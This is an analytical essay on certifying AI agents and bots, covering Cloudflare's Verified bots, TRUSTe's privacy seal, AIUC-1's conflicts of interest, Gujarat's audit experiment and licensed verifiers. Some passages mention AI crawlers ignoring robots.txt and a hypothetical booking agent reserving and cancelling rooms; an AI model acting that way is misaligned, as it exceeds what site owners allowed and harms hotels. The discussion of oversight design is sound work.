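Perplexity's present status is unclear. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, quotes Cloudflare citing the removal as a precedent in October 2026, but doesn't establish whether Perplexity has since regained its status. Cloudflare's documentation on Verified bots, last updated in July 2026, still lists Perplexity's user-driven bot as an example of an AI assistant, but in a list of older categories. Cloudflare's *Bot reference*, updated in August, includes both of Perplexity's bots in a selection of major crawlers and refers readers elsewhere for the verified ones. A website owner would have to check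 Cloudflare's live directory, and even a current entry there might not explain what had happened since 2025. A dated public record of each removal and reinstatement would show whether Perplexity had regained its status, and when.

### Cloudflare's grounds for removal

Cloudflare publishes its reasons for removing a service from what it calls the global allowlist. Besides addresses that other services share or an attacker has taken over, its examples are:

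- The service has security flaws that its operator has not fixed.
- The operator adds a block of addresses that it did not mention when it joined.
- The traffic doesn't match the purpose that the operator disclosed.
- An AI crawler ignores a website's instruction to wait between requests.

The list includes both failures of identity and failures of conduct. An operator whose server was hacked loses its place just like one that lied about its purpose, although the hacked operator needs a quick repair and the other deserves a hearing. Cloudflare describes no notice, suspension or appeal for either. It may well contact operators in practice, but they can't hold it to a procedure it hasn't published.

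Cloudflare now tells applicants why it rejected them, but its treatment of operators facing removal is less clear. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that Cloudflare next plans to let operators claim ownership of their bots and manage live entries, and later to let them ask websites for access. Cloudflare has set no dates for either plan, and neither is an appeal process.

Cloudflare is also moving towards grading bots instead of only keeping or removing them. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced a system that checks whether approved bots continue to respect robots.txt and slow down when a website replies that they are sending too many requests. According to Rijo, the system already runs internally and will place each bot in a "trust band" based on its behaviour over time. Cloudflare intends to publish the bands and eventually let customers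 choose the band at which they start treating a bot's traffic differently, but it has not announced a date.

This should make detection faster, because Cloudflare will no longer depend on customers to notice when a bot ignores their rules. A gradual fall would also give an operator some warning, if it can see its band and the reasons for it.

### Two revocations in ten years

TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, hardly ever revoked one. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites a report of only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years.

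That number alone doesn't prove that TRUSTe was lax. If a certifier has 1,000 members and two break the rules, it records two revocations when it catches and expels both. A certifier of the same size with 100 rule-breakers would also record two revocations if it discovered 10 of them and expelled two, but 98 of its remaining members would be breaking the rules. Few revocations can also mean that a certifier turns away bad applicants or persuades members to fix problems before it has to expel them.

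TRUSTe's handling of complaints is better evidence of which kind of certifier it was. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and found that none had led TRUSTe to require any member to change its operations, privacy statement or practices. None led to a revocation or an on-site audit. Many of the complaints may have been trivial or outside TRUSTe's rules. But if each had independently had a one in a thousand chance of justifying some change, the chance that none did would have been about 3%.

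TRUSTe also wrongly cleared at least one company, Gratis Internet, after looking into complaints about it in 2004. New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy. Edelman attributes TRUSTe's weak record partly to its small staff, which relied on complaints and on websites' statements about themselves, and partly to its dependence on members' fees.

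Certifiers of AI agents could make their revocation counts easier to interpret by publishing how many complaints they received, how many they investigated and the outcomes. They could also test certified agents without waiting for a complaint. For example, a certifier might pose as an undecided traveller, ask 50 certified agents to find a room in Lisbon, and count how many reservations each one made. If each agent made only one, a year without revocations would be much more reassuring.

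## What happens when applicants pay for their own certification?

Under the applicant-pays model, the party that wants a certificate chooses and pays its assessor. A certifier that secretly tested its clients and withdrew certificates from those that misbehaved would therefore lose their fees. The model is common because applicants are willing to pay when the people who rely on certificates are not. For example, thousands of hotels would each benefit a little from knowing how Roomwren's booking agent behaves, but no single hotel would pay for a full examination, and each could hope that another would pay and share the result. Roomwren is willing to pay because the certificate could win it business.

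### How the fee affects the judgement

An audit firm might charge Roomwren €20,000 a year and expect to keep it as a client for three more years if this audit goes smoothly. At a profit margin of 25%, that future business would be worth €15,000. The firm could lose it by rejecting Roomwren's explanation for gaps in the agent's payment log, because Roomwren can hire a different auditor. Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

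If the auditor accepts a bad explanation, it may never suffer for it. Say that a wrong approval has a 2% chance of coming to light and would then cost the firm €300,000 in lost clients and legal fees. The expected cost is €6,000, well below the €15,000 at risk from being strict. A wrong approval pays whenever

value of future business > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

These figures are invented, but the chance of exposure is probably low for AI agents in particular. An agent that changes every month spends most of the year in a configuration that nobody outside the company has tested. If it leaks a passport number, the auditor can plausibly argue that the fault appeared after the audit.

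Letting applicants choose their assessor makes wrongful approval more likely, even if every assessor is honest. Sensiba lists six firms in the AIUC-1 audit market, including itself. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a careless operator, an operator willing to try all six would have a 47% chance of being approved, and the firm that approved it would win the client. The effect on AIUC-1 should be smaller, because AIUC runs the technical tests whichever auditor the applicant picks. Shopping around can only affect the review of documents, settings and logs.

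Certifiers can favor the applicants who pay them even without bribery. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman and others suggesting that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites evidence from credit ratings, where companies usually pay the agencies that rate their debt. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business, and that the difference between the two teams' judgments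 predicted later downgrades.

### AIUC's several jobs

Under AIUC-1, the auditor is only one of the parties with something to gain from a pass. AIUC does most of the other jobs.

| Job | Who does it | Interest in a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating the standard | AIUC, with advice from companies that buy and sell agents | A standard that many companies can meet spreads faster |
| Approving auditors | AIUC, according to Zeltser | More auditors can bring in more applicants |
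| Helping the applicant close gaps | AIUC | Its own advice looks good |
| Testing the agent | AIUC | The client stays |
| Reviewing documents, settings and logs | An auditor chosen by the applicant | Repeat business |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC | The client stays, and may buy insurance |
| Designing and pricing the insurance | AIUC | Commission on the premium |
| Paying claims | A licensed insurer | Premiums, less the cost of claims |

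AIUC itself, rather than an outside body, appears to accredit AIUC-1's auditors. Two of those auditors, Schellman and Sensiba, don't name their AIUC-1 accreditor, but Zeltser and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) both identify it as AIUC. (Mindgard sells tools for testing AI systems, so it has an interest in the market too.) Some descriptions of AIUC-1 say that ANAB, an American accreditation board, approves its auditors, but they seem to confuse it with ISO/IEC 42001. When Schellman (2026) announced its authorisation to audit against AIUC-1, it mentioned ANAB only as the body that had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, and Sensiba also mentions ANAB only in that role. Sensiba's AIUC-1 accreditation is provisional until it completes a witness audit, in which an accreditor normally watches the firm carry out a real audit.

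Zeltser considers this chain of roles the most important question about AIUC-1 and compares it to the credit-rating model that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The security researcher Zack Korman, whose argument both Zeltser and Mindgard report, sees a conflict of interest at every step. The conflict matters most where AIUC has discretion. The standard sets no pass rate for the tests, so AIUC has to judge whether 2 successful attacks out of 40 are acceptable, and a commercial interest could influence a borderline decision without anyone noticing.

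The arrangement has some protections. Security chiefs from large companies advise AIUC through a consortium, and many of them buy agents and want the tests to be hard. But some advisers sell agents. Mindgard lists UiPath and the voice-agent company ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical advice on the standard, and both later held certificates. AIUC also needs a good reputation more than an established certifier would, because a scandal in its first few years could put it out of business. It has to weigh that risk against pressure to grow. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reported in September that AIUC had raised $40 million, and investors will presumably want many certificates and policies in return.

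### How much of a loss does AIUC bear?

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to certify carefully, because AIUC would lose money if it certified and then insured a dangerous agent. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, described insurance in Fortune (2025) as the incentive that makes the system work, with better terms for agents that pass the audit. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a similar argument by an AIUC employee, who says that insurers gain from reducing the risks they cover.

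The early Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products, is a good precedent for the general argument. American fire insurers helped to fund it, and because they paid when buildings burned down, a lenient test would have cost them money.

AIUC's position appears to be different. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies and commits a licensed carrier to the cover, and the carrier issues the policies and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one such carrier. AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums and may receive another if claims are low. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* fits this account, since it reports AIUC's claim that other insurers back its policies, which cover losses of up to $50 million.

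Suppose AIUC earns €30,000 from certifying a doubtful agent. Because the agent has passed, the carrier thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a €5 million loss in a year, and charges a premium of €100,000. AIUC keeps 15% of the premium, which brings its total income to €45,000. If the true chance of a loss is 4%, the expected loss is €200,000, and the carrier bears all of it. Offering AIUC a €5,000 bonus for a year without claims would hardly change its incentives, because a 4% chance of losing the bonus reduces its expected value by only €200. Without the bonus, AIUC would have to bear 22.5% of losses before it stopped profiting from certifying the agent. AIUC's real fees and commissions may be quite different.

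The carrier can still impose some discipline. It can cut AIUC's commission, demand to see the test results or stop providing cover, which would leave AIUC with no insurance to sell. But it may take years to find out that the tests were too easy. Even if the carrier insured ten of these doubtful agents, it would have about a two-in-three chance of a first year without a claim. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, which they need for all pricing. It recommends that the US government set up an incident database to collect this data.

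Insurers would also never pay for many harms. An operator can hold a certificate without buying a policy. If Roomwren's agent books rooms at eleven hotels and cancels ten before the deadline, the hotels lose money but may have no legal claim. Other losses could exceed the policy limit. In Neely's summary of AIUC's case, a $20 coding agent could do $200 million of damage, and a policy that pays up to $50 million would cover only a quarter of that.

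AIUC's reply therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its founders draw. Insurance mainly gives the carrier, rather than the company that runs the tests, a reason to want them to be strict. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing the share of losses it bears, how its commission changes with claims, and how many applicants it has turned down.

### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the applicant-pays model comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator.

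The system had strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Factories in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

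Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something else. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. They randomly placed 233 under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
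- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

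Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants under the old system without warning the auditors. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the rechecks. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the rechecks. The researchers treat that gap as the rate of false compliance reports.

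Under the new system the gap shrank by 23 points, or roughly 80%, to about 5. Several firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the change did not come from better auditors choosing to join. Some false reporting continued. For boiler particles, auditors still placed 39% of readings just under the limit, while rechecks found only 14% there.

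About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that plants in the new system polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. The researchers thought the most extreme readings were genuine, but when they capped them, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

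The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because an accurate report exposed them to much harsher penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of those against plants slightly over it. The researchers estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but called the figures far from definitive.

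### What the experiment can and cannot support

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part worked, or whether pooled fees or assigned auditors alone would make audits honest. The researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher pay without auditing more honestly.

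Two comparisons give some indication of what the separate parts of the new system did, but neither was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked at an old-system plant also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with auditors.

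Most of the package would transfer easily to AI agents. AIUC could already assign auditors to applicants by drawing lots among the six firms. A fixed fee would stop the firms from competing by doing less work, but it would have to vary with the size of the system, since a hotel-booking agent takes less effort to audit than a bank's agent. Rechecks may be easier for agents than for factories, where a tester may have to climb a chimney. A second tester can repeat 40 hidden-instruction attacks on the same version of Roomwren's agent.

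The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. Another laboratory can repeat a pollution measurement, but an agent may respond differently to the same request, and two competent testers could disagree about whether an answer was harmful. A bonus for matching the second tester would then reward auditors for guessing that tester's opinions. The scheme could limit the bonus to questions with clear answers, such as whether the payment tool refused a charge of €1,340, and ask a panel to settle the rest. Testers would also need to keep a frozen copy of the agent, or an honest first test might look false because Roomwren had changed the prompt before the second test.

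The effect on conduct may not transfer to AI agents at all. Factories in Gujarat were legally required to submit an audit (though only around 70% did so each year), and the regulator could cut off their electricity. Roomwren applies for AIUC-1 voluntarily, so a stricter scheme might lead it to improve its agent or to buy a certificate from a less demanding certifier. Honest audits would still help hotels decide whom to trust, but operators wouldn't face the kind of pressure the factories did unless hotels turned away uncertified agents.

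### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | Applicants cannot shop for a lenient firm | A new auditor has to learn the system |
| Pooled, fixed fees | Pay no longer depends on pleasing the applicant | Someone must run the pool and set the rate |
| Random rechecks | False reports are more likely to come to light | Extra tests, and a risk of collusion |
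| Outside accreditation | Incompetent assessors and some conflicting roles | Accreditors see few individual cases |
| Certifier liability | A wrong approval becomes expensive | Higher fees, and disputes over what caused the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | A party with money at stake has to judge the risk | Premiums, exclusions and losses above the limit |
| Public testing | The tester does not need the applicant's money | Taxpayers or donors must pay, so it covers few agents |

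Random rechecks look like the best value. In the earlier example, the auditor had a 2% chance of being exposed for a wrong approval. If the scheme rechecked one audit in five and caught three quarters of the wrong approvals among them, that chance would rise to about 17%, and the auditor's expected cost of a wrong approval would rise from €6,000 to about €50,000. Being strict would then cost the auditor less than wrongly approving an applicant, even if it lost the client. If each recheck cost €10,000, the average cost per certificate would be €2,000.

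Assigning a new auditor every year may waste money when the work is complex. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an assessor would likewise need time to learn an agent with a dozen tools. A three-year assignment with no reappointment would keep most of the benefit. Pooling particularly helps small assessors. Tech Policy Press describes many of the organisations that assess general-purpose AI as small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they examine.

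Accreditation would help with AIUC's overlapping jobs. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), published by NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, covers bodies that certify AI management systems. It makes them responsible for their own impartiality and forbids them to let commercial or financial pressure compromise it. The broader international standard for such certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, also bars them from selling consultancy on the systems they certify. A comparable rule for agents could stop AIUC from helping an applicant repair its controls and then judging the repair. BSI, which itself sells certification, says that hundreds of firms in Britain offer AI assurance and that AI developers provide many of the services, which it links to concerns about independence.

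Accreditation alone is a weak remedy, though. Accreditors generally charge the bodies they accredit, so they have a similar conflict of interest. Gujarat's regulator had certified all the auditors who filed false reports.

Liability makes certifiers pay for bad approvals. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021 a Paris appeal court upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The ruling came more than a decade after France withdrew the implants from sale in 2010, so liability may be too slow to influence a startup that could close within three years. Courts would also have to decide whether an agent's failure came from a flaw the examiners should have found or from a later update. Liability would probably work better alongside a duty to keep test records and a frozen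 copy of the agent.

Public testing does not require a fee from the applicant. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, buys the products it tests in shops, so manufacturers neither pay for the test nor choose the sample. A public body could test widely used agents the same way, by opening an account as an ordinary traveller. It could not cover every six-person company, but its results would show which certifiers had been approving agents that failed its tests.

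### Licensed verifiers for AI developers

Several American proposals would keep private assessors but have a government oversee them. The government would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to certify AI developers against those outcomes. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

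Hadfield and Andrew Freedman of Fathom made the case for private verification in Fortune (2026). They argue that the public sees only what AI companies choose to disclose, so it cannot tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. They also object that the companies that build the models decide what counts as passing, whereas Boeing does not have the only say over whether a plane is ready to fly and drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials. Supporters add that legislators understand AI less well than the laboratories do and that fixed rules go out of date, while private verifiers can keep their standards current and compete to improve them.

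The proposals differ in how much force they would have:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have required the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that audit their management of risk and report to federal overseers. Its sponsor has since revised it. As of 4 December 2026 it was not law, and according to Transformer (December 2026), in "The strongest AI bills yet", the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
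- Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely.
- California's SB 813 would have given developers a shield against injury claims if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in this year's session.
- Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

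These schemes mostly concern companies that develop AI models. An IVO might certify the developer whose model Roomwren rents, but a hotel would learn very little from that certification about whether Roomwren's agent reserves eleven rooms at a time.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out the main objection. Under these frameworks, developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them, which gives the IVOs a reason to be lenient. Supporters are relying on competition to raise standards, but IVOs would compete to please the developers who choose them, and they can win business by being cheap, quick and undemanding.

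Supporters answer that the government can withdraw an IVO's licence, and that an IVO would have duties to the authorities as well as to its client. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes an earlier draft of the federal bill, under which an IVO would have to notify the US attorney general, and those of participating states, if a system fell out of compliance or posed an imminent threat. The attorneys general could then go to court. But this depends on the IVO reporting its own client. A government that sees only the IVOs' reports is in the same position as Gujarat's regulator, which had the power to strike off dishonest auditors but still received many readings just below the limit.

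Random government rechecks would address much of the objection, and so would assigning IVOs to applicants. Connecticut's department could easily assign them, since it will have at most five to choose from. Having so few IVOs is not much protection in itself. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to guard their reputations, but that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight.

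LawAI's essay argues for compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has their own money at stake. This would be stronger than AIUC's present arrangement if the law made the assessor bear a real share of the loss, but developers would still shop for an insurer. Critics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that underpriced risk to win market share and encouraged customers to tick boxes. An insurer also has little reason to worry about a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. CSIS wants the government to prepare a backstop for losses that private insurers cannot absorb, and it also recommends licensing IVOs, so insurance and licensing can be combined.

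Nobody yet knows whether enough companies would pay for certification voluntarily. Panellists at an event described in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* said that industry demand for independent assurance was still too weak and that investors were hesitant. Weak demand makes the conflict of interest worse, because an IVO with few clients depends more on each one.

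### The certifier that charges nothing

A certifier that charges no fee can still have a conflict of interest. Cloudflare doesn't sell Verified status in BotBase, so it loses no certification fee when it rejects or removes a bot. But it earns money from websites and from bot operators who rent its browsers.

Cloudflare's website customers give it a good reason to be strict, since they will complain if a Verified bot ignores their rules, but much less reason to worry about rejecting an honest one. If Cloudflare wrongly rejected Roomwren's agent, a hotel in Lisbon would lose some bookings without knowing it. A certifier paid by applicants is likely to approve too many agents, while a company in Cloudflare's position might reject too many from companies that aren't its customers and be too lenient with those that are. The browser Cloudflare rents out is now classed as Verified, and a competitor's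 browser has to get the same label from Cloudflare.

There is no public evidence that Cloudflare favours its customers. Its removal of Perplexity in 2025 shows that it will act against a well-known company, but outsiders can't tell whether it would do the same to a large client. Cloudflare could help settle this by publishing its approval, rejection and removal rates separately for customers and non-customers. The rates alone wouldn't be enough, because the two groups may behave differently, but an outside reviewer could also re-examine a random sample of decisions without knowing which operators were customers. The sample should include rejections, which the Gujarat rechecks did not need to cover.

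Pooling fees would not help here, because there is no fee. Competition between auditors is part of the problem with AIUC-1, but competition between registries might help, because websites rather than bot operators would choose the registry. A website can already check a Web Bot Auth signature without Cloudflare. If several registries tracked how signed agents behaved, a hotel could drop a registry that let in too many bad agents or kept out too many paying guests.

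## Do certified parties behave better than uncertified ones?

No published study appears to have followed AI agents after certification and compared them with uncertified ones. Studies of older schemes give mixed results. Websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. But American factories with an audited environmental certificate performed better than others from the start and then improved further. Web crawlers are more like AI agents than websites or factories are, but the main studies of them don't compare verified crawlers with unverified ones.

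### When a certificate is good news

Suppose 900 careful and 100 careless booking agents send requests to hotels. A certifier approves 450 of the careful agents and 20 of the careless ones. About 96% of the certified agents are careful (450 of 470), compared with 90% of all agents, so a certificate is some evidence that an agent is careful.

If the certificate becomes so easy to get that 80 of the 100 careless agents have it, along with 450 of the 900 careful ones, only 85% of certified agents are careful, compared with 90% of all agents. A hotel should then trust an agent slightly less for being certified, even though the certifier has approved more than five times as many careful agents as careless ones. A certificate is evidence of care only if careful agents are more likely than careless ones to have it.

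Edelman derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Let *t* mean that a party is trustworthy, *t̄* that it is not, and *s* that it has a seal. P(*t*) is the probability that the party is trustworthy before anyone looks for a seal, and P(*t*|*s*) is the probability once they have seen one:

P(*t*|*s*) = P(*s*|*t*) P(*t*) / [P(*s*|*t*) P(*t*) + P(*s*|*t̄*) P(*t̄*)]

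The seal is good news if P(*t*|*s*) is greater than P(*t*). Dividing both sides of that inequality by P(*t*) and then multiplying by the bottom of the fraction gives

P(*s*|*t*) > P(*s*|*t*) P(*t*) + P(*s*|*t̄*) P(*t̄*)

P(*t*) and P(*t̄*) add up to 1, so subtracting P(*s*|*t*) P(*t*) from both sides leaves P(*s*|*t*) P(*t̄*) on the left and P(*s*|*t̄*) P(*t̄*) on the right. Dividing by P(*t̄*) gives the condition:

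P(*s*|*t*) > P(*s*|*t̄*)

For a seal to predict better conduct, trustworthy parties must hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. The length of the standard and the number of tests matter only if they affect who gets the seal.

The same rule shows how much the seal should change anyone's mind:

odds after seeing the seal = odds before × P(*s*|*t*) / P(*s*|*t̄*)

The fraction at the end, called the likelihood ratio, measures the certificate's predictive value. With the strict certificate it is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, which raises the odds that an agent is careful from 9:1 to 22.5:1. With the easy certificate it is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, which lowers the odds to about 5.6:1.

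### Half a million websites

Edelman applied this test to TRUSTe's privacy seal, using a sample of about half a million of the web's most popular sites, ranked with data from a large American internet provider. He compared TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically.

SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each sign-up form it found, so it could trace any junk mail to the site responsible. It also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

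| | With the TRUSTe seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

If the 924 certified sites had failed at the same rate as the others, about 23 would have failed. The actual number was 50, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Seeing the seal should therefore have lowered a visitor's odds that a site was trustworthy from about 39:1 to about 17:1. That was a reason to be slightly more cautious but not to leave, since nearly 95% of certified sites were still trustworthy.

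Certified sites might have failed more often for reasons unrelated to honesty. A site with sign-up forms and downloads, for example, can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a page of text can, and it may be more likely to buy a seal. Edelman used a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to control for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. When Edelman compared only sites that had forms or downloads, the gap narrowed but remained statistically significant. For a heavily visited site in the model's baseline category, the estimates imply roughly a 7% chance of being untrustworthy with the seal and 5% without it.

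A more serious problem is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. The requirements for TRUSTe's website seal did not restrict spyware, and a site could send its registrants hundreds of emails a week and keep its certificate. Edelman replies that visitors treated the seal as a general sign of good business practice and knew little about the rules behind it. That is a fair defence of the study as a guide for visitors, but the mismatch still makes it a weaker test of whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules. A hotel could similarly misread AIUC-1, because the standard mostly protects an operator's customers.

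Edelman discloses serving on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a for-profit company that stood to gain if people stopped relying on seals, which is a reason for some caution. But if SiteAdvisor had been too harsh on all sites, it would have failed too many both with and without the seal. To produce the gap between the two groups, it would have had to be especially harsh on TRUSTe's members or on the kinds of site that joined.

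### Who wants the seal most

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because shoppers already trust it, while a company that makes its money by collecting email addresses could gain much more. If both pay the same fee and answer the same questions, the company that people have reason to distrust is keener to apply. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partner offers, and giving it a single email address led to 485 messages a week.

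A strict examination changes this because a company like Maxmoolah would have to give up the practices that pay for the seal. The Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American organisation that handles complaints about companies, ran a stricter competing seal called BBBOnLine. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of dealing with complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in Edelman's sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy.

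That is better than the 2.5% among other sites, but the difference was not statistically significant. If BBBOnLine's members had failed at the 2.5% rate, about seven would have been expected to fail, and there would have been about a 7% chance of three or fewer failing. Edelman writes that the favourable result also held among sites with forms and downloads, but the printed table appears to show the opposite. The safest conclusion is that BBBOnLine's members, unlike TRUSTe's, were not clearly worse than other sites and may have been better.

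BBBOnLine's checks also kept its privacy programme small. The programme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later stopped accepting new ones. The bureau's less demanding "Reliability" seal had about fifty thousand members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy programme's members.

Edelman also used old copies of TRUSTe's membership lists to see whether the quality of its members had fallen over time.

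| Date | TRUSTe members | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.6% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

(The last figure is lower than 5.4% because it covers every member, including the 630 that were not in the sample of popular sites.)

The decline fits Edelman's account of how a weak seal can survive. TRUSTe's founders were respectable companies that wanted to avoid government regulation of privacy, and the first members gave the seal a good reputation. Visitors were slow to notice when worse companies joined, so those companies could profit from that reputation. But Edelman judged every list by how its sites behaved at the time of the study. A site that had cheated people in 1999 and closed by 2003 could no longer fail a test, so the early lists may look better than they were.

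AIUC-1 may be at a similar early stage. Its first holders include large companies such as UiPath and KPMG, which would lose a great deal if their agents misbehaved. A good record among them would not show that companies certified later are as careful.

### What TRUSTe said in reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every site it certified had to change its policies, practices or website first. It added that an accreditation programme like its own would err towards rating companies as trustworthy, while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating them as untrustworthy.

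TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had singled out as certified. Two, including Maxmoolah, were no longer in the programme. A third had never been certified and was on the public membership list because of a database error. The fourth was still certified and would have to submit its software to a new programme. Removing all four from the list would leave 46 failures among 920 sites, or 5%, still twice the rate among uncertified sites. Carolyn Hodge, replying for TRUSTe in the comments, wrote that some companies had left the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. That is to TRUSTe's credit, but it also means an outsider with a scanner had found bad members that TRUSTe had missed.

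We can learn very little from the 12% rejection rate without knowing which applicants TRUSTe rejected. Suppose 100 sites apply, TRUSTe rejects 12, and about 5 of the remaining 88 are untrustworthy. If all 12 rejected sites were also untrustworthy, then 17 of the 100 applicants were, nearly seven times the rate among uncertified sites. TRUSTe would have caught most of the untrustworthy applicants and still certified a group that was worse than average. If the 12 were instead honest companies with poor paperwork, TRUSTe would have caught none of the untrustworthy applicants.

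If every site had to change, as claimed, TRUSTe may have made its members better even though they remained worse than other sites. The gap between certified and uncertified parties has two components, selection and treatment. Selection is the difference that would exist between the two groups even if nobody had been certified, and it depends on who applies and whom the certifier rejects. Treatment is the change that certification causes in those who get it.

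For example, suppose that 8% of TRUSTe's members would have been untrustworthy without the seal. The observed gap would then break down like this, in percentage points:

+2.9 (observed gap) = +5.5 (selection) − 2.6 (treatment)

Certification would then have cut untrustworthy behaviour among members by about a third, but the seal would still have been a sign that a site was less trustworthy. The 8% figure is hypothetical, because nobody measured how the sites behaved before they applied. The required changes may have had a smaller effect, since some may only have involved rewording a privacy policy. Any improvement also may not have lasted, and the FTC later accused TRUSTe of skipping more than a thousand annual reviews.

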